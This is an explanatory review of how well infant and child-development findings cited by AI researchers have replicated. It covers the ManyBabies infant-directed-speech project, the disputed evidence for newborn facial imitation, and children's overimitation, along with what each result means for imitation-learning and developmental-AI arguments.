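# How well the child-development findings borrowed by AI research have replicated

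## How infant experiments are tested, and how AI research uses them

Developmental psychology studies how human abilities change from birth onward. AI researchers cite its experiments on infants and young children to argue that machines should learn by imitation, start with some built-in knowledge, work out what people want by watching them, or pick up values the way a child does. The experiments test whether newborns copy facial gestures, whether older children copy pointless actions, and whether toddlers readily help others. They also test what infants expect of objects and number, and whether infants learn abstract rules, understand other people's goals and false beliefs, and prefer helpful characters.

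Most infant studies have come from single laboratories testing small numbers of babies. ManyBabies, a consortium of infancy laboratories, formed in 2015 to repeat well-known findings on a larger scale, and it now has over 800 researchers in more than 50 countries. Its first project confirmed the effect it tested. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that several later projects gave null results, or even the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

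### Looking, reaching and copying

Infants cannot follow instructions or report what they think, so researchers watch what they do. Often, the baby sits on a caregiver's lap in front of a screen or small stage while an observer or an eye tracker records how long the baby looks at each event. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, one event is ordinary and another breaks some rule, such as when a solid object seems to pass through a wall. Researchers take longer looking at the odd event as a sign that the baby expected something else, though this inference is still disputed.

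A longer look could also mean interest, confusion or preference, and McMillan and colleagues concede that the tasks rarely distinguish between these. Babies sometimes look longer at what is new and sometimes at what is familiar, for reasons that Kosie (2023) describes as poorly understood. A researcher who does not predict beforehand which they will look at longer can count either result as a success.

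In choice experiments, the baby sees two objects or puppets and the researcher notes which one the baby reaches for. This is easier to interpret, but each baby contributes only a single yes or no. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* re-examines a study in which 12 of 16 infants chose as predicted. By a one-tailed test, chance alone would produce 12 or more out of 16 about 4 times in 100, just under the usual threshold of 5. If one fewer baby had chosen as predicted, the figure would be about 11 in 100 and the result would not be statistically significant. A result of 12 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

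In copying experiments, an adult demonstrates an action and a coder judges whether the child reproduced it. Schuwerk and Rakoczy (2021), in *Social Interaction in Infancy*, point out that reproduction alone is ambiguous. The child may be mimicking a movement without understanding it, or emulating, which means bringing about the same result without copying how the adult did it. Comparing conditions helps, because mere mimicry would not explain why children copy an action when the adult marks it as deliberate ("There!") but not when the adult marks it as a slip ("Oops!").

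All these methods lose some of the infants tested. In *Minding the gap*, an experiment on mental rotation at five months, the researchers excluded 21 of 69 infants, 15 of them because a trained observer judged them to be crying, irritable or apparently uncomfortable. The observer did not know which condition each infant was in, as good practice requires. The 30% loss was not unusual. Bergmann, Tsuji and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting Replicability in Developmental Research Through Meta-analyses*, found median exclusion rates between 5.9% and 45%, depending on the method. Small details of the setup seem to matter. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, the researchers suspected that a black curtain was upsetting the infants, and saw fewer dropouts after changing it to light green.

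Researchers also have to choose how to analyze the data, including how many trials a baby must complete to be counted. Most looking times are short, but a few are very long, and an earlier paper had urged researchers to always convert them to logarithms before running statistical tests. *Should we always log-transform looking time data in infancy research?*, by Tsui, Frank and Brosseau-Liard, examined that advice. A laboratory can also keep adding babies until the result becomes significant, which raises the false-positive rate well above the nominal 5%. In four of the twelve research areas that Bergmann and colleagues examined, larger samples went with smaller effects. Adding babies until the result is significant would produce that pattern, but so would the sensible practice of recruiting more babies to study subtler effects.

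### What small samples do to an effect

An effect size expresses how large a difference is. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, so d = 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The smaller the effect, the more babies a study needs to reach the same power.

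Infant studies tend to have low statistical power. *Sample size, statistical power, and false conclusions in infant looking-time research* (Oakes, 2017) reviews 70 looking-time articles from 2013 to 2015 and reports that over 80% tested 24 or fewer infants per group. In studies of early language, Bergmann and colleagues found a typical sample of 18 infants and a typical effect size of 0.45. A study with that sample size would detect an effect of that size 44% of the time.

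Low power distorts the published record when combined with publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published and null results to go unpublished. Suppose that babies do prefer one kind of event to another, with a true d of 0.35, and that 100 laboratories each test 16 babies. With so few babies, the preference is significant in a standard two-tailed test only when the observed d reaches about 0.53, roughly one and a half times the true value. About 26 laboratories will reach that threshold by chance, and the average effect among them will be about 0.7. If only those 26 publish, the journals will contain a run of successes and show an effect twice its real size, even if nobody has cheated.

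Oakes estimates that published effects may be about double the true ones, and also warns of false positives. In a hypothetical set of 200 studies, half test for a real effect with 20% power and half test for an effect that doesn't exist. The first half yields 20 significant results and the second half yields 5, so one in five of the publishable findings is false.

Inflated effects can also lead researchers to test too few infants in the next study. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* reports a power analysis in which 32 infants gave 95% power, assuming an effect size of 0.667, the average in published looking-time work. If the true effect were 0.35, 32 infants would give a little under 50% power.

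Researchers can check a finding by repeating the experiment. A direct replication keeps the method as close to the original as possible, so it tests whether the original result was a fluke. A conceptual replication tests the same claim by a different method, so when it fails, it is hard to tell whether the claim or the new method is at fault. In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories follow one preregistered plan. They report their results together whatever the outcome, which removes publication bias.

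A meta-analysis statistically pools existing studies instead of collecting new data. It draws on a wider range of methods and materials than any single project, but it inherits any bias in which studies were published. It also estimates heterogeneity, the variation between studies beyond what sampling error would produce. When heterogeneity is high, the average does not describe any particular experiment very well.

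### ManyBabies 1

Adults in many cultures speak to babies in a high, sing-song voice, and psychologists had long reported that babies prefer it to ordinary adult speech. A 2012 meta-analysis estimated the preference at d = 0.67. The ManyBabies Consortium chose this preference for its first project, *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference* (2020), because the field had good reason to think it was robust.

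Sixty-seven laboratories in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia contributed data on 2,329 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Every baby heard the same recordings of North American mothers talking either to their own infants or to an experimenter. The laboratories measured listening by how long the baby looked at a checkerboard or a light while the speech played. Babies looked for an average of 8.21 seconds during infant-directed speech and 7.38 seconds during adult-directed speech. The effect size was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.42. The preference is real, but about half as strong as the 2012 figure. It is an average across babies, 59% of whom looked longer during infant-directed speech.

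The measured size of the effect depended on decisions unrelated to speech. Each laboratory used the method it knew best for measuring looking. Some filmed or watched babies looking at a central screen (central fixation), some used eye trackers, and some timed how long babies kept their heads turned toward a light or display at one side. The consortium also recalculated the effect under stricter rules about how many trials a baby had to complete.

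| Method | At least 2 trials | At least 4 trials | At least 8 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central fixation | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Eye tracking | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Head turn | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The same data set therefore gives estimates from 0.24 to 0.63. The strict rules exclude many babies, and under the eight-trial rule the eye-tracking laboratories kept only 36% of theirs. Laboratories also chose their own methods, so the advantage of head turning may be due to the kind of laboratory that uses it.

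Much of the drop from 0.67 to 0.35 came from errors in the 2012 meta-analysis. In *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024) rechecked the papers behind that meta-analysis and found misreported effect sizes and conditions wrongly included or left out. After they corrected these errors and expanded the analysis to 30 papers, the published literature also gave 0.35. Adjusting for publication bias lowered the new figure only to 0.28, though assuming more severe bias lowered it to 0.17 or below.

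Meta-analyses and multi-lab replications do not usually agree this closely. Zettersten and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 pairs of them across psychology, in which the meta-analytic effects averaged three times the size of the replication effects. They also calculate that a study needs 66 infants to detect an effect of 0.35 with 80% power. The median sample in the published studies was between 16 and 17.

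### Many babies, one set of recordings

Using the same recordings made results comparable across laboratories, but it also limited what the project could show about other recordings. Michael Frank, the Stanford psychologist listed first on the ManyBabies 1 paper, later described the same general problem in a blog post, *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). That project tested about 1,000 babies in 37 laboratories and did not find a preference for helpful characters, but Frank noted that it was "just a *single* stimulus sample."

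Testing more babies reduces the error that comes from the choice of babies, but not the error that comes from the choice of videos. If an animation runs too fast for infants to follow, testing a thousand of them will only show more precisely that infants do not respond to that animation. Frank cites work on multi-lab studies in which results varied little between populations and a great deal between procedures. To generalise about the phenomenon, a project would have to sample stimuli as well as participants.

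ManyBabies 1 shows some signs of this. North American babies, who heard their own language, showed a stronger preference (about 0.44 standard deviations) than babies elsewhere (0.29). The preference also grew with age, by about 0.05 standard deviations a month, whereas Zettersten and colleagues found no such increase in the published studies. This may be because the fixed recordings suited older babies best, while researchers working alone had matched their materials to the age they were testing.

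Taken too far, this argument could excuse any failed replication, since researchers can always try another video. But Frank allows that the original finding may have been a false positive. He admits that his alternative explanation is uncomfortable too, because a group of experts tried to design an experiment that would produce the effect and could not. The effect may still exist, but if nobody knows how to produce it reliably, it is weak support for claims about what infants in general can do.

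### What AI papers take from a child finding

AI researchers who cite this work often use three terms from machine learning. Imitation learning trains a machine to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, as when a robot learns to fold towels from recordings of people folding them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or rewards that would explain behaviour, so a machine given the same recordings might infer that the people want a tidy cupboard. Value learning is a broader term for any way a machine learns human goals, norms or moral preferences from data or interaction.

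*The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2020) draws five lessons from infants for machines that learn without labelled examples. How much a failed replication weakens an argument that uses such a lesson depends on the role the lesson plays in it.

Sometimes AI researchers use the finding as an illustration. For example, an engineer might mention in the introduction to a paper on learning from demonstrations that babies imitate too. If babies turn out not to imitate, the introduction needs correcting, but the method works as well as before.

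A finding can also serve as proof that a kind of learning is possible. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) draws on babies' repeated visual experience of individual objects to find a way to generalise from few examples. For this use the finding has to be true, because an ability that infants lack proves nothing about what can be learned. The effect can be small, since a dependable effect of 0.35 would show that at least some infants have the ability. The argument also depends on an accurate account of what the infants had already seen and heard, because without one the training set may only look small.

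The finding matters more when researchers use it to argue for building a capacity into a machine. They argue that because infants have the capacity very early, designers should give it to machines as an inductive bias, a leaning toward some generalisations over others before any data arrive. This argument requires the effect to be real, the psychologists' interpretation of it to be right, and the capacity to be present without much learning. A looking-time result can replicate and still fail the second or third condition. If any condition fails, only the argument from infants is lost. The built-in component may still help the machine, and an engineer can test this by training the machine with and without it.

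Finally, infant experiments supply test items. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapts them into tasks that test whether a machine can discern an agent's goals and preferences. A machine's score on these tasks does not depend on how babies behave, but the claim that infants pass where machines fail requires the infant result to hold. That claim also requires a common scale, and none exists. A machine gets a percentage, while the infant evidence is a difference in average looking time between groups of trials, and no looking time corresponds to 100%. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* acknowledges this. It uses findings that it describes as well established through repeated experiments, and adds extensions of them that might suggest new experiments with infants. If nobody has yet tried an extension with babies, a machine's failure on it does not show that the machine does worse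 than they do.

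## Do newborns imitate faces?

Neonatal imitation is the claimed ability of newborns to copy facial gestures, such as sticking out the tongue. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies began to copy faces at around 8 to 12 months, and in the mid-1970s most of his field agreed. Then *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977) reported facial imitation in babies two to three weeks old. Psychologists built theories of social learning on this result, and AI researchers still cite it, but other laboratories have often failed to find the effect.

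### The 1977 experiments

A baby copying a hand movement can compare her own hand with the adult's, but she cannot see her own face. To copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, she has to match a movement she sees to one she can only feel. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. If babies can solve it before they have had any chance to learn how, they must be born with some way of making that match.

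Because a moving face might simply excite a baby, and an excited baby might stick out her tongue more, Meltzoff and Moore compared babies' responses to different gestures rather than to a gesture and a blank face. In the first experiment, six babies aged 12 to 17 days watched an adult push out his lips, open his mouth, stick out his tongue and move his fingers one after another. After each 15-second demonstration, the adult held a blank face for 20 seconds while a camera filmed the baby. Students who did not know what the baby had seen then judged which gesture she was most likely imitating. They chose each of the four gestures most often when the adult had shown that gesture.

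The adult could repeat a demonstration if a baby had not been watching, and Meltzoff and Moore saw that he might unwittingly keep repeating it until the baby happened to match. In their second experiment, 12 babies aged 16 to 21 days sucked on a pacifier during the demonstration, so they could not respond until the adult had resumed a blank face and removed the pacifier. Over the next 150 seconds, the babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing a tongue stuck out than after seeing an open mouth or during a baseline period with no gesture. The same was true of mouth opening.

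Parents seemed unlikely to have trained the babies, because Meltzoff and Moore had not told them what the study was about, and most were astonished at the idea that babies so young could imitate. Reflexes, each triggered by one adult gesture, also seemed an unlikely explanation, because the babies copied four different gestures and their responses varied. Meltzoff and Moore proposed instead that babies represent seen and felt movements in a common form and actively work to match the two. They later developed this into a model called active intermodal mapping (Meltzoff and Moore, 1997).

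The babies in both experiments already had at least 12 days of experience. As evidence that the ability is innate, the 1977 paper reported recent observations of six newborns, one of them 60 minutes old, but gave no data on them.

### Eleven models at four ages

Most of the studies that followed were small and compared only a few gestures. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 babies at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. The team expected to find imitation and wanted to know whether the babies who imitated most would later develop stronger social abilities.

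At each visit, an experimenter showed the baby 11 demonstrations for a minute each. Four were facial gestures (tongue protrusion, mouth opening, a happy face and a sad face), two were hand gestures, and three were sounds ("mmm", "eee" and a click). The other two were objects that moved a little like a face: a spoon poking out of a tube, and a box opening. Coders counted how often the baby made each of the nine human gestures during each demonstration. The researchers considered a gesture imitated only if babies made it significantly more often during the matching demonstration than during each of the other ten, which served as controls.

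None of the nine gestures met the test for imitation. For six of them, seeing the gesture modeled made no detectable difference to how often babies produced it. Results for the other three were mixed among the 64 babies with enough data to follow across the four ages.

| Gesture the babies made | More often for the matching model than for | No significant difference from | Less often than for |
|---|---|---|---|
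| Tongue protrusion | Tube, box, finger pointing, grasping, "mmm", "eee", click | Mouth opening, happy face, sad face | None |
| Happy face | Tube, box, finger pointing, grasping | Tongue protrusion, mouth opening, sad face, "eee", click | "Mmm" |
| "Mmm" sound | Box | The other nine | None |

Sticking out the tongue came closest to passing. Babies did it more when they saw a tongue than when they saw any of seven other models, but they did it about as often when they saw the three other facial gestures. If the study had used only one of its ten controls, the conclusion would have depended on which one. With mouth opening as the only control, as in Meltzoff and Moore's second experiment, the babies appeared to imitate the tongue at 1 week (p = 0.028) and at 9 weeks (p = 0.002). With the happy face as the only control, they did not appear to imitate it at any age.

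The same thing happened with other gestures. Nine gestures at four ages make 36 tests, and in 14 of them babies made the matching gesture significantly more often when they saw it than when they saw at least one of the ten controls, but never more often than for all ten. Even when watching someone stick out their tongue, only about half of the babies at each age stuck out their own at all.

### The reply from researchers who had found imitation

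Thirteen researchers in the field, including Meltzoff, published a rebuttal, *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, 2018), listing 11 flaws that they said would hide real imitation. Earlier studies that found imitation had typically shown each baby one to four gestures, and seeing 11 in a row might have tired or confused the babies in Oostenbroek's study. Only 25 of the 106 babies completed every test at every age. Some babies were drowsy, and the experimenter balanced them on her lap instead of using a padded seat. Newborns also cannot yet say "ee" or click their tongues, so nobody should expect them to copy those sounds.

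The babies also saw each gesture for 30 seconds at most. Meltzoff and colleagues cite a 1991 review of 23 studies in which every study that showed a gesture for at least a minute found imitation, compared with 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less.

One of the flaws could help explain the tie between tongue and mouth. The babies always saw these two gestures one right after the other, and 45 of the 64 saw the tongue first. Meltzoff and colleagues argue that newborns are slow to organise a response. If so, some babies may still have been responding to the tongue when the open mouth appeared, and the coders would have counted this delayed imitation as evidence against imitation.

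The rebuttal also criticized the rule that the matching model must beat all ten controls. If newborns do imitate and each comparison has 80% power, then on average 8 of the 10 comparisons will be significant. If the comparisons were independent, all ten would be significant only about 11% of the time. They all use the same matching model, which makes that outcome more likely than 11%, but the rule is still strict.

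Meltzoff and colleagues instead compared the tongue model with the average of the ten controls. By this test, babies imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.40.

But this test is too lenient, because babies could pass it without imitating. Suppose they stuck out their tongues 0.7 times per 15 seconds when watching any of the four facial gestures, and 0.4 times when watching anything else. Only three of the ten controls are facial gestures, so the control average would be 0.49, well below the 0.7 for babies watching someone stick out their tongue.

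The real data roughly resemble this example. Babies at four ages were tested with ten controls, and in 39 of the 40 comparisons they stuck out their tongues more when shown a tongue than when given the control. A general response to facial gestures explains the 28 comparisons with objects, hands and sounds, but it predicts a roughly even split in the 12 with other facial gestures. At least 11 of those 12 went the way imitation predicts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three comparisons at each age share the same tongue-model score, and at least half of the 12 differences were not statistically significant. Newborns may still slightly imitate tongue protrusion, which is the only gesture the reanalysis covered.

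Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues (2019) responded in *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis*. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) then reported on 71 of the babies, followed to 18 months. The researchers measured how well the children copied actions on objects, shared attention with an adult, imitated in synchrony and recognised themselves in a mirror. They also used the rebuttal's more generous scoring, although they considered that scoring statistically liberal and post hoc. Even so, tongue-protrusion scores predicted none of the later behaviours, and the average correlation was close to zero.

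This is evidence against the idea that newborn imitation is the foundation of later social abilities, but weaker evidence about whether newborns imitate at all. A baby's tongue-protrusion score at one age barely predicted her score at another (correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.28), and a measure that unstable is unlikely to predict anything a year later.

### What 336 effect sizes show

Davis, Redshaw and colleagues (2021), in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, pooled 336 effect sizes from 26 papers on babies up to six weeks old. On average, babies made the matching gesture more often than in control conditions (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96). But most individual effects clustered around zero, and some very large ones from a few institutions pulled the average up. The largest effects tended to come from the least precise studies, with no corresponding group of imprecise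 studies showing null or negative results, a pattern that publication bias would produce.

The Queensland study supplied 225 of the 336 effects, but including it did not significantly change the average. The statistical model also allowed for many effects coming from one study.

If poor methods explain the failures, studies with better methods should find larger effects. Davis and colleagues tested 13 aspects of method that at least two earlier reviews had called important, including how long babies saw each gesture, how long they had to respond, how many gestures they saw, how alert they were and whether they sat in a padded seat. None of the 13 significantly affected the size of the effect overall, but the corresponding author's institution did. Six of the 16 research groups consistently found imitation, and the rest did not.

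Davis and colleagues see at least two possible explanations for why some research groups find imitation and others don't. Newborns may imitate, and the successful groups may share some technique that their papers don't describe. For instance, over half of the studies did not report whether the babies had seen the experimenter's face before the test, which Meltzoff considers important. Alternatively, newborns may not imitate, and some groups may have got positive results through the many choices researchers have about what to count, analyze and publish.

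The meta-analysis is not enough to decide between these. With only 33 independent samples, it could have failed to detect a difference in method that affects the results. The seven researchers who wrote it also have a stake in the answer, since they all co-wrote the 2016 paper. But defenders of the effect disagree about the right method. Meltzoff and Moore advised researchers to keep babies from seeing the experimenter beforehand, while another review recommends a session to familiarise them. A 1983 replication tested six babies, to match the first experiment of 1977, and found no imitation. Meltzoff and Moore suggested that it should have tested more.

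The case for a broad inborn ability to copy faces is therefore weak. A small effect limited to sticking out the tongue is more plausible, but it would not show that babies are born with a general ability to match movements they see with movements they feel, because a single gesture could have a simpler cause.

### Excitement and learning

Arousal is one possible explanation for the apparent imitation. Babies also stick out their tongues in response to music and flashing lights, and some psychologists think they do it whenever something excites or interests them, as a way of exploring with the mouth. They may just find an adult's tongue interesting to look at, which would explain why tongue protrusion is the gesture newborns most reliably appear to copy.

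Meltzoff and colleagues reply that all 11 models in the Queensland study moved and attracted attention, so there was no reason to expect one to be more arousing than another. But they also criticize the study because the experimenter's face was visible behind her moving fingers, and faces strongly attract young infants. If so, a facial gesture may well be more arousing than a spoon in a tube. Still, arousal does not explain everything. Babies stuck out their tongues less when the experimenter was making sounds than when she was sticking out her tongue, and it is not obvious why a face making sounds should be less arousing.

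If babies cannot imitate at birth, they could still learn to do so later. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes and others argue that babies learn to match facial expressions by association, from mirrors and from people who copy them. When a baby smiles and her mother smiles back, the baby sees a smile while feeling herself smile. On this account, after many such pairings, seeing a smile begins to activate the movement. Virginia Slaughter, the senior researcher on the Queensland study, told Medical Xpress (2016) that her laboratory had found parents imitating their babies about once every two minutes. At that rate, an hour of play would give a baby about 30 pairings.

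Until recently, the evidence from infants was mostly correlational. In one study, babies whose mothers imitated them more at 2 months showed more activity in the brain's movement areas when they watched facial expressions at 9 months. But mothers and babies share genes, so inherited sociability may explain both the mothers' imitation and the babies' brain activity.

Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, tested the learning account by giving 4-month-olds a toy book to play with every day for two weeks. Half of the babies got a book with a mirror, and the other half got one with the mirror covered. Parents reported that babies in the mirror group looked at their own reflection for about 18 minutes a day, compared with 7 minutes in the control group. Before and after the two weeks, the babies watched videos of other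 infants moving their mouths or eyebrows. Electrodes on the babies' faces recorded whether the corresponding muscles became active, and a sensor net on the scalp recorded brain activity.

After the training, babies in the mirror group showed a stronger response over the part of the right hemisphere that controls the face. Their facial muscles showed no increase in mimicry, and neither group mimicked the videos to a statistically significant degree before or after the training.

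The brain result is also less secure than it looks, because 34 of the 52 babies in that analysis had too little usable data from the first session. For those babies, the researchers used their group's average instead, as they had said in advance they would. The groups still differed in an additional analysis of the second session alone. So seeing their own faces seems to change how babies' brains respond to other faces, as the learning account predicts, but the experiment did not produce any imitation. The babies were also four months old, so the experiment cannot rule out some weaker ability at birth.

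### Newer tests of newborns

New studies of newborns have produced conflicting results. Barbosa (2017), in *Are you like me?*, followed infants from the first week of life to three months. The infants watched an adult stick out her tongue to one side, a toy-like ape robot do the same, and a pen move. The sideways movement is a useful test because general excitement should not favour one direction. Barbosa expected to replicate Meltzoff and Moore's findings but saw no imitation at any age. Other researchers continue to report imitation, including babies up to three days old copying finger gestures and head movements.

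Researchers from both camps have been planning a joint test as the sixth ManyBabies project. ManyBabies' *MB6 Team Meetings*, notes on discussions in 2023, describes a proposal to compare tongue protrusion with finger movements. Coders can easily tell these apart, whereas Slaughter called mouth opening "a nightmare" to code.

Some participants worried that comparing only two gestures could mislead. Seeing a tongue might excite babies, and excitement might make them stick out their tongues more and move their fingers less. Babies would then stick out their tongues more after seeing a tongue, and move their fingers more after seeing fingers, without imitating either. Mark Nielsen, who co-wrote the 2016 study, replied that the project should first establish whether babies match gestures at all and investigate the reasons later. A positive result would therefore support the original finding without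 showing that Meltzoff and Moore explained it correctly. In 2026, Richmond and colleagues still described the project as upcoming.

### Newborns in robotics and AI papers

AI papers that cite the 1977 experiment often use it as evidence that imitation is present from birth, although the babies in it were 12 to 21 days old. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the 1977 paper for imitation by babies as young as 42 minutes, but the youngest baby the paper mentions was an hour old.

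Whether newborns imitate faces makes no practical difference to much of imitation learning. *Visual Imitation Made Easy* (2020), which cites the 1977 experiment, teaches a robot arm to push and stack objects. People first demonstrate the task with a hand-held grabber fitted with a camera, and a neural network learns to predict the movement from the image. The robot arm has the same kind of grabber at its end, so its view of the task closely resembles the view in the demonstrations. Using matching equipment mostly avoids the correspondence problem.

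Robot faces cannot avoid the problem in this way. To copy a smile, a robot has to turn an image of a human face into commands for the motors that move its own. Engineers can write this mapping by hand, or have the robot make random expressions in front of a camera and learn which commands produce which face. The second approach is close to what Heyes thinks babies do with mirrors and parents. An October 2025 paper on robot faces still cites the 1977 result, more than nine years after the Queensland study, but neither approach would need to change if newborns turned out not to imitate faces.

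The finding matters more to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), which proposes that machines should develop somewhat as children do, starting with simple competences and building more complex ones on them. The paper treats the innateness of imitation as established. In such a proposal, the facts about babies help determine what the machine starts with and what it has to learn.

If babies learn to match faces during their first months, a machine modelled on them should begin without that ability. It would need the experience that babies seem to learn from, such as a partner who copies its movements. It also could not use facial imitation to acquire its first social skills, because it would need social interaction to learn to imitate faces. Designers could still build imitation in if tests showed that it helped.

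*The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, the 2020 paper that draws five lessons from infants, handles the finding more carefully and cites the critical literature. Its general advice on learning without labelled examples does not depend on newborns imitating. If Heyes is right, facial imitation would even be a good example of such learning, because babies learn through ordinary play to match what they see with what they feel.

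## Why children copy unnecessary actions

Children of three and four copy adults more than they need to. If an adult taps a box twice before opening it, many preschoolers will tap it twice too, even when they can see that the tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation. Many laboratories have found it, but how often children do it depends heavily on the task and the setting, and psychologists still disagree about why they do it. AI researchers have recently begun to compare language models with children on overimitation, and how to interpret the results depends on which explanation is right.

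### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 3- and 4-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box. Only some of the demonstrated actions helped release the treat. When the box was opaque, both groups tended to copy everything, which was reasonable because they couldn't see which actions mattered. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees dropped the useless actions, but the children still copied them.

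Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named the behaviour "overimitation". They proposed that children who see an adult deliberately do something to an object automatically take the action to be part of how the object works. Children in their study kept copying when the experimenters left them alone after the session. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, cite this as hard to explain socially, because a child who only wanted to please the adult could have stopped.

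In *'Over-imitation'*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018. They count copying as overimitation only if the learner could have seen that the action was unnecessary. By this definition, a child who copies every action on the opaque box is learning how the box works rather than overimitating. They also distinguish overimitation studies from experiments in which an adult does something odd that works, such as switching on a lamp with her head.

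Other researchers have replicated the basic result. Barbarroja, Ordin and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation fidelity increases with age in boys, but not in girls*, tested 87 children aged 3 to 6 at schools in Catalonia. They used two tubes bound together in an upside-down T, with no opening between them. An adult pushed a stick twice into the upright tube, which achieved nothing, and then once through the horizontal tube, which pushed out a container with a potato crisp in it. Children copied no less faithfully when the tubes were transparent than when they were opaque, and there was weak statistical evidence that they copied slightly more. Every child used the opaque tubes first, so some may have been repeating a routine that had already got them a crisp.

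The difference between children and other apes has also held up. Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is overimitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, demonstrated visibly useless actions to 77 children aged 3 to 5 and to 46 bonobos. The children readily copied the actions, but none of the bonobos did.

Publication bias may have inflated the rates of overimitation in the 54 reviewed studies, but the behaviour is often easy to observe. Hoehl and colleagues also cite evidence that children and adults overimitate when they do not know they are in an experiment. The whole phenomenon is therefore unlikely to be an artefact.

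### How much the rate varies

Toddlers copy unnecessary actions much less than older children do. In *I wanna be like you*, Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025) showed 16- to 21-month-olds how to open three boxes. Each demonstration had two necessary actions and one unnecessary one, such as tapping the lid. The toddlers reproduced 89% of the necessary actions and only 16% of the unnecessary ones. The rate for unnecessary actions rose to 35% when the researchers also counted loose approximations and actions that came after the toddler had found the toy. An earlier study of children aged 23 and 30 months found similarly low rates of 16% and 18%.

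Copying then increases through the preschool years, and adults do it too. If children copied simply because they were mistaken about how boxes work, we would expect them to do it less as they grow up.

Whether children copy unnecessary actions also depends on the task and the audience. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged 5 to 8 five very simple tasks with no hidden mechanism. Some children watched a woman demonstrate each task from across the table, and the others watched her on a laptop. The experimenter then asked each child to reach the same goal as quickly as possible.

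| Task | Unnecessary action | Copied after live demonstration | Copied after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a toy lion out of a box | Stroking the top twice | 72% | 31% |
| Get a toy duck out of a box | Tapping the top twice | 70% | 31% |
| Build a tower of blocks | Turning one block full circle | 70% | 23% |
| Get a toy elephant out of a box | Sliding the box along the table and back | 65% | 19% |
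| Make a paper fan | Tapping the paper on the table twice | 23% | 15% |

In one experiment, with one age group in one city, the rate of copying unnecessary actions ranged from 15% to 72%, and 38% of the children never copied any. The claim that children overimitate is true of most samples, but it is little help in predicting what a particular child will do.

Children may also copy unnecessary actions more often in the laboratory than in daily life. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that a child who has just watched an adult carefully perform a strange sequence of actions may think the task is to show that she was paying attention. The sessions are playful, the objects are new, and wasting a few seconds has no bad consequences for the child.

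Findings on sex differences are inconsistent. Barbarroja and colleagues found that boys copied more faithfully as they got older, while girls did not change, perhaps because the youngest girls were already copying closely. An earlier study of Serbian and French children found more overimitation in boys, but Horner and Whiten reported no difference between the sexes.

Researchers have also studied children outside Europe, North America and Australia. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) tested Kalahari Bushman children aged 2 to 13. As Marsh and colleagues note, these children overimitated too, and did so more as they got older. Berl and Hewlett (2015) got a different result with the Aka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin. According to Barbarroja and colleagues, Aka children were unusually likely to achieve the goal in their own way, and they switched to faithful copying only at about age seven.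 A 2021 study by Fong and colleagues compared how children aged 4 to 6 used tools on a puzzle box. Children from a rural indigenous community in Malaysia copied more faithfully than children in Malaysian towns or an Australian city.

These results show that overimitation is not limited to Western children in university laboratories. They also count against the idea that it develops on the same schedule in all children. Culture's contribution is harder to determine because different teams used different tasks, and changing the task alone can move the rate of overimitation by 50 percentage points. Giving several groups the same box, as Fong and colleagues did, is more informative than comparing one team's Aka children with another team's Kalahari children.

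### Mistaken belief, norm or friendship

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations. The first, suggested by Lyons and colleagues, is that children wrongly believe the extra action helps. In a weaker version, they are unsure what the action is for, so they copy everything to be safe and refine the method later. The second is that children may see that the action has no effect on the box but think it is part of how they are supposed to do the task, like shaking hands before a chess game. The third is that they may copy to be like the adult, or to be liked by her.

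The results of Marsh and colleagues are strong evidence, at least in school-age children, against the idea that children copy unnecessary actions because they mistakenly believe the actions help. After the five tasks, each child watched short sections of the demonstrations again and rated every action on a five-point scale from "sensible" to "silly". On average, children rated the unnecessary actions between 1.4 and 2.2 points sillier than the necessary ones. If anything, they rated the unnecessary actions they had copied as sillier than those they had not, although this result only just reached significance. The ratings don't settle the matter, because a child can think an action is silly and still suspect that it helps, but it seems unlikely that a 7-year-old thinks stroking a box is part of opening it.

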